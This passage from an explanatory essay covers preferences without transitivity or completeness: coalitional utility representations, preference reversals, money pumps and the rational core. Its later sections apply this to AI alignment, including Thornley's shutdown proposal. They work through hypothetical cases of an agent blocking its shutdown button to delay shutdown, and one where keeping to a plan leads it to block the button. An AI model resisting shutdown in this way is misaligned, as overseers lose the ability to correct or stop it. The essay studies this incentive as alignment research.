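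A theorem of Theodore Bergstrom and Mark Walker, which doesn't use independence, already showed that a best lottery exists. The new result is that one can be found among the extreme points of the set of available lotteries. If an acyclic agent can choose any lottery over a compact set of prizes, those extreme points are the sure prizes, so some sure prize is at least as good as every lottery and the agent never needs to randomize.

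The result also simplifies choices under constraints. Suppose an investor can choose any lottery over amounts from 0 to 1 with a given mean and variance. Then there is a best lottery with at most three possible outcomes. More generally, if the first m moments are fixed, there is a best lottery with at most m + 1 outcomes.

### Equilibrium between such agents

In a game, a mixed strategy is a lottery over a player's own actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player finds its own strategy at least as good as any alternative, given what the others do. John Nash proved that equilibria exist when every player maximizes expected utility. Hara and colleagues extended the result to players whose preferences satisfy independence and are complete, continuous and acyclic, provided that each player's set of actions is compact.

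Their proof replaces each player with a utility function that belongs to all of that player's coalitions, then applies Nash's theorem to the resulting game. In the equilibrium, no player can increase that function's expected value by changing strategy. Since the function belongs to every one of the player's coalitions, no change benefits all the members of any coalition. The original game may have further equilibria, because its players have ties between some options that these functions rank strictly.

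This argument doesn't work for players with cyclic preferences. For example, the one-player game in which the majority agent chooses among x, y and z has no equilibrium. But Hara (2022) proved in *Coalitional strategic games* that an equilibrium exists whenever each player has only two pure strategies, even if the players' preferences are cyclic. Independence helps explain why. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, any two mixtures of actions a and b differ only in how much probability they put on each, so the player ranks them by its preference between a and b. Its best reply is the action it prefers, or any mixture if it is indifferent. The player therefore always has a best reply, and its best replies form a convex set, as the usual fixed-point proof of Nash's theorem requires. With a third action, its preferences can form a cycle and leave it without a best reply.

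Hara has in mind games in which each player is a group of people, such as a firm that decides by majority vote. The paper also distinguishes Nash equilibrium from an equilibrium in beliefs, in which a mixed strategy represents what others expect a player to do and the player need not randomize.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In experiments that Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began in 1968, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet asked for more money to give up the second bet. Economists call this preference reversal. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who studied it in 1979, thought it was inconsistent with people having preferences and choosing what they like best.

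A bet's selling price is the lowest sum above which the agent strictly prefers cash to the bet. If strict preference is transitive, reversals cannot occur. If the agent strictly prefers a sum to the chosen bet, it also strictly prefers that sum to the rejected one, so the rejected bet can't have the higher price.

Hara and colleagues expected acyclic agents to be immune as well, and were surprised that they are not. For any pair of bets of this type, they constructed an agent that satisfies every axiom except transitivity, has no cycles and still shows the reversal. In a small example on the same pattern, the safe bet is an 80% chance of $10 and the long shot is a 20% chance of $50. The agent has three selves, each of which always prefers more money, and the table gives the sum that each self considers exactly as good as each bet.

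| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| First self | $8 | $7 |
| Second self | $3 | $2 |
| Third self | $4 | $9 |

The coalitions are the first and second selves, and the second and third. The first and second selves both prefer the safe bet to the long shot, so the agent does too. But the second and third selves would agree to sell the safe bet for any sum above $4. The first and second selves would agree to sell the long shot only for more than $7, and the second and third only for more than $9. The agent therefore chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $7. Its preferences contain no cycles, because the second self belongs to both coalitions.

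This refutes Grether and Plott's claim, since an acyclic agent always has a best option. It also casts doubt on experiments that use the prices a person puts on two bets to infer which one the person prefers. It doesn't show that real reversals happen for this reason. Several researchers argued in the 1980s that violations of independence could produce reversals, but later experiments by Amos Tversky, Graham Loomes and others suggested a deeper cause.

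### Why risk aversion may not favour diversification

If a risk-averse expected utility maximizer is indifferent among several assets, it finds any portfolio of them at least as good as each asset alone. Hara, Ok and Riella asked whether this still holds without transitivity, for agents whose selves all like money and dislike risk.

If a risk-averse agent is indifferent between two assets, x and y, it finds a portfolio of the two at least as good as either one. Since the agent finds y at least as good as x, every coalition contains a self that agrees. That self dislikes risk, so it values the portfolio at no less than the weighted average of the two assets' expected utilities, and hence at no less than x. No coalition can therefore block the portfolio in favour of x, and the same reasoning applies to y.

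With three assets, the result fails even for justifiable preferences. In the counterexample, one self is risk-neutral, with v(t) = t. The other has utility 4t for amounts up to 1/8 and (4t + 3)/7 above that, so it values extra money much less beyond 1/8.

| Asset | Payoff | Risk-averse self | Risk-neutral self |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/8 for sure | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| y | 1/2 with probability 5/8, otherwise 0 | 0.446 | 0.313 |
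| z | 1 with probability 3/8, otherwise 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| One-third x, two-thirds z | 17/24 with probability 3/8, otherwise 1/24 | 0.417 | 0.292 |

The two selves rank x, y and z in opposite orders, so the agent is indifferent between any two of them. But both selves prefer y to the portfolio in the last row, so the agent does too. The portfolio contains only x and z, and it is at least as good as each of them, as the two-asset result implies.

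Incompleteness alone would not cause this. If a unanimity agent is indifferent among three assets, so is every one of its selves. Each risk-averse self then finds any portfolio of those assets at least as good as each asset alone.

### The rational core

If an agent's preferences are intransitive, it is unclear which of them an adviser or a policymaker should respect. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, propose using only those that the agent could plausibly be sure of. They define the rational core as the largest set of the agent's weak preferences that is transitive, satisfies independence and is consistent with the agent's other preferences. Consistency here means that if the agent finds p at least as good as q and q at least as good as r, and at least one of these two preferences is in the core, then the agent also finds p at least as good as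 r.

For the justifiable agent that compares 0.6, 0.55 and the coin toss, the core includes the preference for 0.6 over 0.55 but neither of the ties with the toss. The agent finds the toss at least as good as 0.6, so if the core ranked 0.55 at least as high as the toss, the agent would have to find 0.55 at least as good as 0.6, which it does not. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that if all the selves strictly agree about at least one pair of lotteries, the core of justifiable preferences is the unanimity relation for the same selves, which is the preference relation of the agent with gaps.

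They also prove that, under mild conditions, the core of a person's preferences over money never shows preference reversals. One condition is that if a lottery is at least as good as another, any lottery that offers a better chance of more money than the first is also at least as good as the second. In the example with the safe bet and the long shot, the agent strictly prefers $5 to the safe bet and is indifferent between $5 and the long shot. Its preference for the safe bet over the long shot can't be in the core, since the safe bet would then have to be at least as good as $5. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok take the result as support for interpreting the core as the preferences a person is sure of, and suggest that reversals come from comparisons people feel conflicted about. This remains an interpretation, since nobody can observe that feeling directly.

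The core can be very small. In the majority agent, it contains none of the three strict preferences that make up the cycle. In the veto agent, it also excludes the preferences for x over y and for y over z. If x were at least as good as y in the core, the tie between z and x would force the agent to find z at least as good as y, which it doesn't. The same tie rules out the preference for y over z. The first self's utility function does rank x above y and y above z, so an adviser who maximized it would recommend x, but one who relied on the core could not recommend x over y or y over z.

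## Whether AI agents would be pushed from many utility functions to one

An advanced AI system might start with preferences that no single utility function fits. According to the coherence argument, the threat of loss would push it towards preferences that one function does fit. The debate about this in AI alignment has mostly concerned agents with preferential gaps and transitive preferences, which the unanimity representation describes. It has not drawn on Hara, Ok and Riella's general theorem, so any conclusion about AI agents with intransitive preferences is an inference from that theorem.

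### Whether gaps expose an agent to loss

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the coherence argument. Dutch book theorems mention sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument for expected utility, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent without them would lose anything. Thornley also points out that Omohundro, in his original derivation, overlooks completeness and mistakes acyclicity for transitivity. This matters because the veto agent's preferences have no cycles, yet no single utility function represents them.

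The remaining argument is that agents with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped. In the simplest case, an agent owns a Fabergé egg (A). A dealer offers to swap it for the agent's long-lost wedding album (B), and then to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar, which would leave the agent with the egg and one dollar less (A−). The agent has a preferential gap between B and A, and also between B and A−. It might therefore accept both trades and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

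It might also refuse either trade, since its preferences do not require it to accept. Thornley proposes a policy that removes the risk by having the agent never choose an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg will therefore refuse the egg less a dollar and keep the album.

Thornley's policy also blocks Gustafsson's more elaborate pump, in which an agent pays a cent to keep its apple. That pump works only if the agent might accept an orange less a cent after refusing the orange for free, which the policy rules out. The agent can keep the apple by refusing all four offers, so it has no reason to pay.

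Thornley also argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If it strictly prefers A to B, the policy rules out B and leaves C. Choosing C would go against its preferences only if it strictly preferred B to C. By transitivity, it would then strictly prefer A to C, so both remaining options would be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A. The proof assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from the end, and has transitive strict preferences.

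Gustafsson would object that a rational agent ignores the options it has already turned down. This matters if the question is what rationality requires. But a prediction about AI systems has to assume that they won't follow a policy that takes those options into account. The money-pump argument doesn't support that assumption, and a system only needs to remember what it has refused to follow such a policy.

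### The same policy without transitivity

The justifiable agent's strict preferences are transitive, so Thornley's proof applies to it. Without the policy, the agent could swap $0.60 for a coin toss for $1, and then the toss for $0.55, because it treats the options in each swap as tied. Under the policy, it refuses the second swap because it has already given up $0.60. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity doesn't work against this agent either, because it assumes that a small fee breaks any tie, and small fees don't break this agent's ties.

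The policy fails for the veto agent, which strictly prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z. Suppose it can take x now or choose between y and z later. Since it considers z as good as x, it might turn down x. The policy then forbids y, which is worse than x, so the agent must take z even though it strictly prefers y.

The agent can avoid this problem by planning ahead. Of the three outcomes, only x has no strictly better alternative, so the agent can decide on x at the start and take it. The same method works for any agent whose preferences satisfy independence and contain no strict cycles, as long as it knows the possible offers and has finitely many plans.

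1. Without strict cycles, at least one plan has no strictly better alternative. The agent adopts such a plan.
2. Suppose it later reaches a point where it strictly prefers another continuation to the planned one. When it made the plan, it had some probability of reaching that point.
3. By independence, replacing the continuation would have made the whole plan strictly better. This contradicts step 1, so the agent never has to act against a strict preference to keep to its plan.

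This argument does not assume completeness or transitivity. It does assume that step 2's probability is above zero and does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, and that the agent keeps to its plan when a tie would permit a change. The majority agent cannot use the method when x, y and z are all available, because for every plan there is an alternative it strictly prefers. Avoiding loss is therefore a reason to remove strict cycles, but not to adopt a single utility function.

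*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by the economist Sami Petersen, formalizes a similar idea for agents with gaps in their preferences. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences neither force it into a sure loss nor allow it to accept one. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first discards every plan that is strictly worse than another, and every plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then choose any remaining plan that was not strictly worse, at any earlier stage, than another remaining plan.

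Petersen proves that the rule makes agents invulnerable, including under uncertainty. For agents that pick their favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof doesn't require this assumption for agents that reason backwards from the end. Petersen also has a paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

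Petersen assumes that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference, but does not assume transitivity. The justifiable agent and the veto agent both break this condition, because their ties close cycles that contain strict preferences. Any complete agent that meets the condition is transitive, so the results extend the case for incomplete preferences but not for complete, intransitive ones.

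### Whether the selves would strike a bargain

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that even if an agent with several utility functions can avoid losses, it might do better by all of them if it acted as though it had only one. If separate agents with these utility functions would trade with each other, he argues, then a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would commit in advance to act as if those trades had happened. He had not worked out the mathematics when he made this argument.

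Suppose Lederman's consumer has a unanimity representation in which one self counts apples and the other counts oranges. A coin toss will decide whether the consumer is offered four apples for two oranges or four oranges for two apples. The consumer can decide beforehand which trades to accept.

| Plan | Expected apples | Expected oranges | Weight on apples that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept neither | 0 | 0 | None |
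| Accept only the first | 2 | −1 | 2/3 or more |
| Accept only the second | −1 | 2 | 1/3 or less |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 | From 1/3 to 2/3 |

A consumer that refuses every trade its selves disagree about will accept neither trade, although both selves would gain if it committed to accepting both. Each of the other three plans (accepting both trades, only the first, or only the second) maximizes some weighted average of apples and oranges.

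This holds generally for an agent with finitely many selves that can randomize among its plans. If no other plan is better for some self without being worse for another, the agent's plan maximizes some weighted average of the selves' utilities. This is because an agent that trades at inconsistent rates wastes something. For example, it might plan to give two oranges for one apple in one situation, but refuse to give one orange for two apples in another, equally likely one. Both selves would do better if it reversed these decisions. The more kinds of trade the agent plans for, the narrower the range of weights that fits its plan.

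Hara and colleagues' formula for the best lotteries implies a similar result for complete agents. Even the veto agent's best plan maximizes at least one utility function, so nobody could tell from a single such plan that the agent has more than one self.

Wentworth and Petersen disagree about whether this amounts to completing the agent's preferences. Wentworth says that an agent following Petersen's rule first picks a plan and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so they are completed at that point. Petersen replies that picking a plan does not change which plans were acceptable. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it did not prefer the hay. If it faced the same choice again, it might go to the water.

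Which description fits an AI system better depends on how far ahead the system plans. A system that makes a single plan for its whole future will act on one set of weights permanently. A system that plans each task separately could use different weights for each, and would miss the gains from trade between tasks. Wentworth's argument is strongest for systems with long-term goals, which are the systems people worry about most.

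Petersen also considers agents that discover options they had not thought of. If they learn only of new routes to outcomes they already knew about, their choices between incomparable outcomes remain as arbitrary as before. New outcomes can settle some of these choices, but not all. If outcomes fall into classes, and the agent can compare outcomes in the same class but not in different classes, at least as many outcomes stay open as there are classes. This bound assumes that comparability is transitive, which is false of the fruit consumer. The consumer can compare gaining five apples and five oranges both with no change and with gaining four apples and losing two oranges, but cannot compare no change with gaining four apples and losing two oranges.

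The bargain also depends on independence. Accepting both trades gives the consumer the coin toss that Lederman uses to object to independence. A consumer that satisfies negative dominance instead of independence could decline the commitment even though every self expects to gain from it.

### Gaps as a safety measure

Some alignment researchers want AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. *The shutdown problem*, also by Thornley, proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two courses of events in which they shut down at different times. Such an agent would still have preferences among courses of events with the same shutdown time, so it could do useful work, but it would have no incentive to give anything up to delay shutdown.

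Thornley's argument against completeness starts from an agent that prefers one long course to another. If the agent is indifferent between the worse long course and a short one, it must prefer the better long course to the short one, which gives it an incentive to delay shutdown. This step holds only if improving one of two options always breaks indifference between them, which is not true of the justifiable agent. A designer could therefore get the same lack of preference between short and long courses from preferences that are complete but intransitive.

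Thornley adds the Timestep Dominance Principle because gaps between sure outcomes do not determine what the agent does when its actions change the probability of shutdown. Under this principle, the agent prefers one lottery to another if the first does at least as well on average for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one.

In Thornley's example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. Leaving it alone gives a 90% chance of shutdown at the second step, with a total utility of 1, and a 10% chance of shutdown at the third, with a total utility of 3. Blocking it reverses the probabilities but lowers each total utility by one. An ordinary expected utility maximizer blocks the button, for an expected utility of 1.8 instead of 1.2. An agent that follows Thornley's principle leaves the button alone, because that gives a higher total utility at either shutdown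 time.

The principle conflicts with independence, as we can see by mixing each option half and half with a third lottery. That lottery gives a 50% chance of a total of 10 with shutdown at the second step and a 50% chance of a total of 0 with shutdown at the third.

| Lottery | Average utility if shutdown is at step 2 | Average utility if shutdown is at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 |
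| Block the button | 0 | 2 |
| Leave, mixed with the third lottery | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Block, mixed with the third lottery | 8.3 | 1.3 |

After mixing, blocking has the higher average at both shutdown times, so the principle favours it. The order of the averages reverses because mixing changes how much each part of the lottery contributes to them. For instance, if the agent leaves the button alone, its total is 1 in most of the cases that end at the second step, which pulls down their average. By Theorem 1, an agent that follows the principle in all such cases has no coalitional representation, with one self or with many.

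Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets the third lottery or the choice about the button. An agent following the principle would prefer a plan to block the button before the toss, but would prefer to leave the button alone once it faced the choice. If it kept to its plan, it would block the button. Keeping to a plan protects agents with gaps from loss, but here it would defeat the purpose of the gaps. Thornley has since replaced this version of the proposal, but any version that compares average results for each shutdown time needs an answer to the same problem, because those averages do not mix in the way independence requires.

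### How much a single utility function would settle

Even if an AI system were pushed towards a single utility function, its behaviour would still depend on which function it ended up with. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a forum post from May 2026, points out that a utility function can cover an agent's own actions and history as well as the state of the world. For instance, a trading program could assign a utility of 1 to doing what a profit-maximizing trader would do, if that is legal, and to making no trade if it isn't. This program maximizes utility but has a built-in constraint against breaking the law.

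The post concludes that the expected utility argument is weak, and that people should argue directly about which agents are easier to train, more competitive and more stable when AI systems do AI research. It concedes that training on results is often simpler than training on conduct, since a trading firm sees its profits every day but may wait years for a court ruling on its conduct. It also says the commercial reasons for building constrained agents will probably weaken as systems approach superintelligence.

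In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI side by side, and thinks that knowing what goals a system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than having a formal model of how it makes decisions. The coalitional representation could be one of the models used. Unlike a model with one utility function, it can describe a system that serves a committee and inherits the committee's cyclic preferences.

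*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) questions four assumptions behind much alignment work: that utility functions describe human behaviour well, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy an aggregate of their preferences. The theory of Hara, Ok and Riella bears most directly on the last two. If a person has no settled rate of exchange between income and enjoyable work, an assistant that maximizes one utility function has to supply a rate, so its advice will express a preference that the person does not have. An assistant that uses several utility functions could instead recommend an option only when all of them favour it, and leave the remaining choices to the person.

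### What a test of an AI system would have to measure

A single forced choice does not show that a system has a preference, because a system with no preference still has to choose. Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice, so a system that sometimes picks A and sometimes B lacks a preference between them. An experimenter could distinguish a preferential gap from indifference in a language model by asking the same question many times, then repeating the test with one option slightly improved.

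The unanimity agent and the justifiable agent both show a gap on Thornley's test, so even repeated answers cannot tell them apart. The test shows that no single utility function fits an agent's choices, but not whether the agent's preferences violate completeness or transitivity.

Independence needs a separate test, in which the experimenter mixes a third lottery into both options and checks whether the choice changes. A choice between lotteries depends on the probabilities the system assigns as well as its preferences, so the experimenter has to state the probabilities and check that the system accepts them. Comparisons between sure outcomes cannot replace this test, because an agent that follows the Timestep Dominance Principle could pass all of them and still reverse its decision about the shutdown button when a coin toss comes first.
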